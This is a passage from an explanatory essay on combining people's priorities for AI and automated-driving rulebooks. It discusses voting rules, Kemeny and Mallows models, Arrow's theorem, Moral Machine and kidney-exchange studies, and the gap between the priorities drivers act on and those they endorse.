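Because every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model again ranks by total votes, which gives L, P, D. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. This rule favors broadly acceptable options. L comes first because every driver ranks it first or second, even though three of the five rank P above it.

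This result depends on opinions about delay. If the last two drivers changed their order to L, P, D, then P would have 8 votes to L's 7 and move to the top, even though nobody had changed their mind about P against L. Preparing the data differently can also change the winner. If the researcher first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's answer, the model ranks norms by how many pairs they win, which puts P first. Halpern and colleagues note that many AI developers reduce votes to majority labels before fitting.

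Another problem is that when a model has to score options through shared weights, as a weighted ordering of norms does, the fitted scores can rank one option above another that every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

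Kemeny's method picks the order with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is a pair of norms that one driver ranks the other way. For the five drivers, P, L, D has 4 disagreements and L, P, D has 5, so the method puts P first. In the three-driver cycle, each driver's own order has 4 disagreements and every other order has 5, so the drivers' three orders tie. If three drivers had the order P, D, L and two had each of the other two orders in the cycle, P, D, L would win, overriding only the narrowest majority, the 4 to 3 for L over P.

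Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard in general, like finding the strict order with the fewest errors. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) gives a fast method for cases where everyone supplies a complete order, and its result has at most twice the minimum disagreement. The exact order is easy to find if the majorities satisfy stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) points out that most popular statistical models of rankings, including Bradley–Terry, assume stochastic transitivity, so a researcher who fits one of them assumes that the population has no majority cycle.

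### One shared order, or several groups?

The Mallows model assumes that everyone has a noisy version of the same central order. As *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) defines it,

probability of an order = θ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs on which the order differs from the central one, θ is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller θ is, the more people agree. The most likely central order is the Kemeny order, so this model gives Kemeny's method a justification: if people differ only by random error, the order with the fewest disagreements is the best estimate of what they share.

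The Mallows model fits badly if people really disagree. Suppose 60% of a large population has the order P, L, D and 40% has L, D, P. The best-fitting model has P, L, D at the center and θ of about 0.43.

| Order | Actual share | Mallows prediction |
|---|---|---|
| P, L, D | 60% | 43% |
| L, D, P | 40% | 8% |
| P, D, L or L, P, D | 0% | 37% |
| D, P, L or D, L, P | 0% | 12% |

More than a third of the people in the predicted population hold priority orders that nobody actually holds. A mixture model, which gives each of several groups its own order or weights, would fit these data perfectly with two groups.

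The observer needs more than one choice from each person to find the groups. If half of all drivers cross and half wait, every driver may be undecided and equally likely to do either, or half may always cross and half always wait. One choice per driver can't distinguish these populations. Two choices can, because undecided drivers repeat their first choice only half the time, while the others always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preferences.

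Several systems from 2026 use this idea to train AI models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that describes each annotator by weights on a few shared reward functions, so a person needn't belong to just one group. *PrefMoE* (2026) routes comparisons to several specialized components. With 10 annotators it did about as well as a single-component model, but with 100 it did much better, because the single-component model had to fit too many conflicting criteria. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses a different gap in the data by using how long people take to answer to estimate how strong their preferences are, which helps in calculating an average.

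### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

One way to combine people's priorities is to keep only those they all share. All five drivers rank L above D, but they disagree about P, so the shared rulebook ranks L above D and leaves P incomparable with both. At the obstacle, waiting is then better than crossing, and squeezing past is incomparable with either. The car may wait, as three of the drivers would, or squeeze past, as the other two would.

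The planner must still choose what to do when two rules are unranked, though. If it breaks ties by travel time, the car will always squeeze past, so the minority's preference will prevail. Leaving two rules unranked also doesn't always mean that people disagree about them. In one Reasonable Crowd comparison that depended on left versus right clearance, which the experts had left unranked, 11 of Helou and colleagues' 14 annotators preferred the same version.

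Requiring unanimity lets one eccentric driver remove a priority. A lower threshold avoids this but can bring cycles back. In a cycle of k norms, each person can agree with at most k − 1 of the k priorities, so average support for them is at most (k − 1)/k. With 14 rules, only a threshold above 13/14, or about 93%, guarantees no cycles.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for combining people's rankings could meet five conditions:

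- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one alternative above another, so does the result.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The result for two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives, which can be norms or courses of action. His theorem applies differently to each way of combining priorities.

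| Procedure | What the theorem implies |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | It can return a cycle |
| Bradley–Terry with everyone voting on every pair | The result for P and L can depend on opinions about D |
| Kemeny, or the center of a Mallows model | The same |
| Averaged weights | Nothing, because they use more information than rankings |
| Mixture of groups | Nothing, until someone combines the groups' orders |
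| Disputed pairs left unranked | The result is not a complete ranking |

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averaging, but averaging adds one person's utility to another's. Arrow thought such sums made no sense, which is why he considered only rankings, and the example of Ana and Ben shows what can go wrong. If people share one order and make mistakes, as the Mallows model assumes, their choices about delay are evidence about where P and L belong, so breaking the last condition is not a defect in that model.

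*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly to reward models, which work with continuous scores, but argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is free of value judgments. The examples above support this even without Arrow's theorem, since Bradley–Terry and Kemeny produced different top priorities for the same five drivers.

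### The Moral Machine

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) is the largest attempt to combine people's priorities. It uses 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people made between outcomes of crash dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. The paper describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. It uses a noisy-choice model to fit one weight per feature for each person, then averages the weights across people. For a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights.

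Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost any reasonable voting rule would pick the same outcome from their summary model. This is true only because averaging has already removed the disagreement among people.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a Borda count among the voters' individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging was therefore a good shortcut for a vote among the models, but this comparison doesn't measure how well the models matched the voters.

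There is reason to doubt that they did, because each voter gave only about 14 answers. In simulations with 20 voters and 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice 74.6% of the time. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will usually fit a voter's answers perfectly. As with the driver's single crossing, nothing then limits the size of the weights, even though larger weights give a voter more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too little data for accurate individual models, but expect much of the noise to cancel out. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

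Another objection concerns the purpose of the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that one of the website's creators described its original aim as purely descriptive, yet several of the same researchers proposed using the answers to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their system only if there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle the matter.

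The answers also differ between regions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analyzed 39.61 million decisions and measured nine preferences in each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A clustering algorithm sorted the countries into three groups:

- The Western group contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young over the old is much weaker than elsewhere.
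- The Southern group contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It has a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger ones for sparing women, the young and people of high status.

The clusters resemble an established map of world cultures, and they also appeared among people who looked only at the pictures, so translation probably doesn't explain them. But before clustering, the researchers rescaled each preference to have the same spread across countries, so a preference on which countries barely differ counted as much as one on which they differ a lot. Country averages also hide disagreement within countries, and the respondents were volunteers. The clusters are good evidence that average answers vary by region, but they don't show that everyone in a region shares a ranking.

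### Kidneys for strangers

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied pooled scores to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people which patient attributes should and should not affect priority. They kept the three that people most often said should: age, health-related behavior and general health. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, which combined an age of 30 or 70, light or heavy drinking, and a history of skin cancer or none.

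The researchers pooled the 8,092 judgments in a Bradley–Terry model. A 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. They also fitted one score per attribute, which is closer to a weight per norm. These scores multiply a patient's total by about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for past cancer. The totals printed in the published table don't multiply consistently, so several appear to be attached to the wrong profiles.

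The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. In 20 simulations of five years each, it matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. Every profile had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the highest-scoring patients were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the difference occurred among patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types.

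Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more that patient's transplant is worth. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's score is nine times as high, even if each person has only a slight preference. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993. The matches hardly changed, so the order of the profiles mattered far more than the exact scores. That result may not hold for a system that uses the scores to weigh one patient against two, which Freedman and colleagues designed theirs not to do.

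### Who counts as a demonstrator

Before combining priorities, someone has to decide whose to include. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats this as a question for social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking annotators. Annotators may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about some independent fact, or speak for the public.

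For a driving rulebook, the reason for consulting people determines whom to ask and how to treat a dissenting minority. If annotators stand in for a car company's engineers, an answer the engineers would reject is an error. If they provide evidence about what is safe, the company should ask people with good judgment about safety, and a minority may be wrong. If they speak for the public, the sample has to represent everyone the car affects, and the minority's views count in their own right. The Reasonable Crowd annotators all had to be experienced drivers, so people who mostly walk had little say in how much room a car should leave pedestrians. Freedman and colleagues say that a real kidney exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons, not just online workers.

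Weighting people equally is also a choice. In the Moral Machine data, the countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. Counting every respondent equally gives the country with the most respondents the most influence, while counting every country equally gives each respondent in the smallest sample over 4,400 times as much influence as one in the largest.

Small samples make minorities hard to recognize. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech. It warns that with three annotators per post, a split vote may reflect a real difference in standards or one person's misreading. If everyone had the same standard but made mistakes 16% of the time, about 40% of posts would get a split vote.

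### One ranking, local rulebooks or a vote on each case

A single compromise ranking makes cars predictable to pedestrians, and regulators can inspect it before any car uses it. But it may satisfy few people or, like the average of Ana's and Ben's priorities, lead to a choice nobody wants. With the five drivers, it also has to go against either the three who put clearance first or the two who put it last.

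Local rulebooks reduce the number of people overruled if disagreement follows geography. Suppose 60% of a country ranks P first and 40% ranks it last. If everyone in one half of the country ranks P first but only 20% of people in the other half do, giving each half its own rulebook reduces the overruled share from 40% to 10%. If both halves are split 60 to 40, separate rulebooks change nothing. Local rulebooks are practical, since traffic law already varies by place, but they can build local prejudice into cars. Awad and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing characters of high status. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, despite the strong worldwide preference for sparing the young.

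A further step would be to give each owner a personal rulebook. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalization with an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, so a single model serves the 40% badly. The argument works well for chatbots, because the person who chooses the style also reads the answer. It is much weaker for clearance, because the owner chooses the distance but the pedestrian bears the risk.

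Fitted models can vote on each case in place of people. Such a vote can take the size of each violation into account, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on a general order. People who are outvoted in one case can also win in another. But a group that always disagrees with the majority in the same way loses every time, and the decisions may be inconsistent with one another. The three drivers' models would make a car cross rather than wait, wait rather than squeeze past, and squeeze past rather than cross, depending on which two options the road allowed.

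If all three options are available, the car could choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option, or mix of options, beats it on average in a majority vote. For the three drivers, it gives each option a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues report that, when voters make few mistakes, this method has essentially the best worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so it doesn't protect a permanent minority. Choosing each group's preferred option with probability proportional to the group's size would, but a car representing the five drivers would then squeeze past the pedestrian in 40% of such encounters.

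These approaches can also be combined. A common rulebook could contain the priorities that nearly everyone shares, and local authorities could settle the rest. This suits rulebooks, which allow partial orders, and it protects minorities from having a disputed ranking imposed on them everywhere. It also gives minorities a veto, so if including a priority required 93% agreement, a group of 8% who put their own convenience above clearance could keep the priority of clearance out of the common rulebook.

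## Priorities people act on and priorities they endorse

Suppose an algorithm has inferred the driver's weights exactly: 10 for clearance (P), 2 for the line (L) and 1.5 for delay (D). A car that uses these weights crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6, just as she would. She may still object if she thinks that impatience makes her drive badly and that delay deserves a weight of only 0.5. With that weight, waiting has a penalty of 3 and crossing has a penalty of 6, so she wants the car to wait. The inferred weights correctly describe her revealed priorities, the ones she acts on, but these differ from her endorsed priorities, the ones she accepts on reflection.

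Her judgments of other drivers may match neither how she drives nor the priorities she endorses. She might cross the line herself, call a stranger reckless for doing the same, and decide after some thought that crossing is fine if the road is clear.

| Target | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| What people do | Driving logs and demonstrations |
| What they judge reasonable in others | Votes on videos, as in the Reasonable Crowd data |
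| What they accept after reflection | Answers given with time, facts and a chance to revise |

Which priorities to infer depends on what they will be used for. A self-driving car needs to know the priorities human drivers act on to predict whether one will pull out in front of it, but the fact that people act on those priorities is not enough reason for the car to drive by them.

### Speeding

A driver who speeds to arrive sooner puts saving time ahead of obeying the limit. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) shows how common this is at places where nothing forces drivers to slow down. In 2024, 43% of cars broke the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did on motorways. Only 9% did on single-carriageway roads with a 60 mph limit, where cars averaged 51 mph. Most drivers on those roads probably didn't want to go faster, so their compliance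 doesn't show that they value the limit.

In a survey by the British road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 61% of respondents admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the past year. This is compatible with the 43% figure, which counts cars passing a sensor rather than people over a year.

Researchers have to ask drivers whether they approve of what they do. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers about what they had done in the past 30 days and how dangerous they thought it was. The published percentages don't show how each person answered both questions, but they imply a minimum overlap. If 38% of drivers read messages while driving and 91% consider this very dangerous, at least 29% must be in both groups.

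| Behavior | Did it in the past 30 days | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Minimum who fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove 15 mph over a freeway limit | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Drove 10 mph over a residential limit | 37% | 61% | 0% |
| Ran a red light when they could have stopped | 28% | 78% | 6% |
| Read a text or email on a phone | 38% | 91% | 29% |
| Drove while struggling to keep their eyes open | 20% | 95% | 15% |

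At least three quarters of the people who read messages while driving consider it very or extremely dangerous. By contrast, there might be no overlap between the people who speed on freeways and the people who consider it that dangerous. These figures are therefore much better evidence of a gap between behavior and belief for phone use than for speeding, even though speeding is the familiar example.

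Someone can think a risk is serious and still worth taking, so asking drivers about danger is also an imperfect way to learn what they endorse. An older survey by the same foundation asked whether speeding was acceptable. Claims Journal (2015) reports that 44% of drivers had recently gone at least 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, and that 65% called this completely unacceptable. So at least 9% of drivers, or a fifth of those who sped, had done something they considered completely unacceptable. The true share is almost certainly higher, because it would be this low only if every driver outside the 65% had sped.

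### Speeding that drivers endorse

Some drivers who break a speed limit are still acting within their own standards. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes towards Speeding* (2026) reports a survey of 16,598 American drivers. On average, they thought a car on a residential road with a 25 mph limit had to reach 33 mph to be "speeding". But when asked to choose a limit for the road before learning the real one, they chose 26.2 mph on average, close to the 25.8 mph they expected the limit to be. Many drivers seem to endorse the limit with a tolerance of several miles per hour. Such a driver can go 30 mph without breaking the rule as she accepts it, so the observer should adjust the threshold before concluding that she ranks the limit low.

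In the same survey, 49% of drivers also agreed that keeping up with traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. If the observer's list contains only the limit and delay, the algorithm will attribute these drivers' speed to haste. Only 25% of drivers said that they often or always speed to arrive sooner, while 31% do it to get around slow drivers and 21% to avoid holding up traffic. In a focus group for the same project, a retired woman said she was never in a hurry, admitted that she speeds anyway, and wondered why. A high weight on avoiding delay would fit her driving, but she doesn't endorse that priority, and it may not be her motive.

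Compliance is just as ambiguous. When drivers were asked what keeps them from exceeding the limit, 79% mentioned speeding tickets and 35% said that speeding isn't the right thing to do. An observer who sees a driver slow down near a police car could mistake fear of a fine for respect for the limit. The inferred weight would then overstate how much she cares about the norm and predict her behavior badly on a road without police.

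### One rule for others and another for oneself

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also asked about a device that slows the car to the speed limit unless the driver overrides it. For this question, the researchers did match each person's answers.

| Attitude to the device | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Want it in their next car | 35% |
| Don't want it themselves, but want it for at least half of the listed groups of drivers | 40% |
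| Neither | 25% |

People in the middle group may not be hypocritical, because the list included people convicted of serious speeding offenses, and a careful driver can consistently want more control over dangerous drivers. But an observer who asked this group only about other drivers' cars would overestimate the priority they want the limit to have in their own.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found a similar pattern in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In one of their six studies, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that always protect their passengers. They also disapproved of enforcing the sacrifice by law, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that people would accept it if everyone had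 to make it. Both sets of answers were hypothetical, so the study compares what people approve of with what they say they would buy, not with what they actually buy.

Driving simulators come a little closer to real behavior than questionnaires do. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld et al., 2019) compared choices in traffic dilemmas between virtual reality and text, with and without time pressure, and found that the method made little difference. This is somewhat reassuring about questionnaires. But nobody can get hurt in virtual reality either, so choices under both methods could differ from real driving in the same way.

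In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Liu, Ghate and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They generated dilemmas between pairs of values and inferred each model's ranking from its choices. In open-ended conversations, the models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice answers. A ranking inferred from questionnaire answers may therefore not describe how a model behaves with users. The comparison doesn't show which ranking, if either, the model would keep after further reasoning.

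### Fixing the top priorities in advance

A method can include endorsed priorities by letting law or experts set the highest ones and learning only the rest from people. *ScenicRules* keeps its safety-critical rules on top in this way, and weighted STL always ranks trajectories that satisfy the formula above those that violate it. A fixed top tier prevents results like those of the learned models that rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. It also supplies priorities for serious conflicts that observers rarely see.

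D'Amato and colleagues would also fix the traffic code, partly to preserve democratic control. If cars follow the code strictly, legislators can change how fast those cars go by changing the speed limit. A car that learned its priorities from driving logs might keep going at the old speed until human drivers slowed down.

But someone still has to interpret the law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state traffic laws, requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance. Whether the driver behind the obstacle may cross the line can depend on whether staying in the lane is still practicable after a delay of 6. D'Amato and colleagues accept that engineers need some judgment to turn such phrases into numbers. The obvious way to find out what is reasonable is to watch people or ask them, which again requires choosing between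 the three targets.

A fixed tier also stays in place when it is wrong. Suppose experts rank the speed limit above keeping pace with traffic, but driving at the limit among much faster cars turns out to cause crashes. Even if people's choices and votes all reflected this problem, an algorithm allowed to reorder only the lower tiers could not correct it. A fixed rank is therefore easier to defend for avoiding collisions than for obeying the speed limit, where people disagree about the right exceptions.

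### Letting people revise the learned ranking

Another remedy is to show people what the algorithm has inferred and let them correct it. The weights 10, 2 and 1.5 mean little to most drivers, so the observer should translate them into choices, such as giving up a unit of clearance from a pedestrian to avoid seven units of delay. If the driver finds that choice shocking, she can rank clearance strictly above delay, or lower the weight of delay to 0.5, which raises the break-even delay from about 6.7 units to 20.

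The review can also correct her factual mistakes. Driving ten miles at 80 mph instead of 70 saves about one minute. A driver who believed she was saving five minutes may change her mind about whether the risk is worth it, without changing how much she values a minute.

However, people may change their ranking when they review it. Some participants in the kidney interviews changed their minds while explaining their decisions. This could be an improvement, if they were thinking about a feature properly for the first time, but it could also be an effect of having to justify themselves to an interviewer.

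People may also approve a ranking they don't want to be held to. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 35% of drivers wanted a speed limiter they could override, but only 23% wanted one they couldn't. If a driver tells her car never to speed and then overrides it every morning, the car's designers have to decide whether the overrides are lapses, which the car should resist, or evidence that she no longer endorses her instruction.

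The opposite problem is that people may revise their principles to excuse their habits. The survey included 13 statements that the researchers treat as justifications for speeding, such as "Going a little bit over the speed limit isn't really 'speeding'". On average, 43% of drivers leaned toward agreeing with them. But one of the 13 is that driving with the flow of traffic is safer than obeying the limit, which a driver could sincerely believe after careful thought. Agreement alone doesn't show whether she is giving a reason or making an excuse. It would help to ask whether she accepts the same reason from other drivers and drops it when she learns the facts are different.

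### Predicting choices from values

A third remedy is to ask people what they value and work out which norm serves those values better. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) tested this on an app that shares locations within a family. In one example, a father wants his eight-year-old daughter to share her location when she reaches the park. He also wants no notifications between 3 and 5 p.m., when he has a meeting. If she arrives at 4, the app has to break one of his two requests.

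The 396 participants played the role of a parent or a child. Each divided a pie chart among five values (friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility) to show how much each value mattered in general. They then wrote requests to solve everyday problems and filled in a pie chart for each request to show how much it supported each value. When two requests conflicted, they used a slider to show which one they preferred. There were 1,067 such conflicts.

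The model favors the request whose pie chart is closer to the person's own. For each value, it computes

|share in request 2 − person's share| − |share in request 1 − person's share|

A positive number favors request 1. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to learn how much weight to give the difference on each value. They compared predictions from these differences with predictions from two simpler facts: which request was newer, and whether a request required or prohibited sharing.

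| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Which request was newer | 68.4% |
| Newer request and values | 75.1% |
| Newer request and type of norm | 77.6% |
| All three | 77.9% |

Values clearly improved predictions when the model otherwise used only which request was newer. When the model also included the type of norm, adding values raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about three more correct predictions out of 1,067. Kayal and colleagues report that the improvement in fit is statistically significant, but they don't test the models on new choices. The setting was also artificial, with adults playing eight-year-olds. The newer request always appeared on the right of the slider, which may have led more participants to favor it.

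Part of the weakness may come from the distance measure. Suppose safety makes up 30% of the father's own chart, 50% of the chart for the request to share, and 20% of the chart for the request for quiet. Because 20% is closer to 30%, the request for quiet scores better on safety, although safety is a much larger part of the reason for sharing. The charts also can't show that one request serves all five values better than the other, because every chart adds up to 100%.

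A deeper problem with testing endorsed values by how well they predict choices is that the test counts every disagreement between the two as an error. Values can correct behavior only where they disagree with choices, and if the two always agreed, the observer could ignore the values. A better test would find conflicts in which a person's values favor one request and her choice favors the other, show her both, and ask which one the app should have followed.

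### Whether data can settle what should come first

All these remedies assume that something other than behavior should count. The argument for this is that behavior alone cannot show what ought to take priority. With unlimited data, an observer could establish that drivers act as if saving time outranked the speed limit. But to conclude that cars should rank them the same way, the observer needs another premise, such as "cars should do what drivers do". More observations of drivers can't support that premise, because it isn't a claim about how drivers behave.

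This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that an observer can't infer what a person wants from her behavior without making assumptions about her errors. Even an observer who knew exactly what every driver wanted would have to ask whether a car should act on it.

One reply is that reflective judgments are also data. Researchers can record what people accept once they know how much time speeding saves, how it affects crash risk, and what pedestrians think of it. If a driver who habitually speeds still says, knowing this, that her car should keep to the limit, her judgment is a better reason for the car to keep to the limit than her driving record is for it to speed.

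The reply is good, but it replaces the missing premise with another one, that cars should do what people endorse on reflection. This premise is more plausible for choices that affect only the driver, because it holds her to her own standards. When others bear the risk, a driver could reflect carefully and still undervalue pedestrians. People also endorse different things. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety sorted American drivers into five groups by attitude. One group (21% of drivers) sees safe driving as part of being a good person, while another (16%) thinks the driver, not the system, should decide how fast to go. More reflection might or might not bring these groups closer together.

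Reflective judgments can be as unstable as the answers to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas. Kayal and colleagues had participants fill in the chart of their general values at the start and end of one session. Consistency ranged from 0.75 for friendship to 0.52 for privacy, where 1 is perfect. Participants had spent the time in between thinking about privacy conflicts, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but we can't distinguish this from noise using the charts alone.

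An observer who wants to know which priorities people endorse has to ask more than once and allow for error, just as when inferring priorities from choices. Unlike choices, answers can come with reasons, and some reasons can be checked. If a driver says that her car should go 10 mph over the limit because this is safer in fast traffic, crash data can show whether she is right. If she says that arriving a minute earlier is worth the added risk to pedestrians, crash data can't refute her, and the pedestrians have as much right to judge that trade-off as she does.
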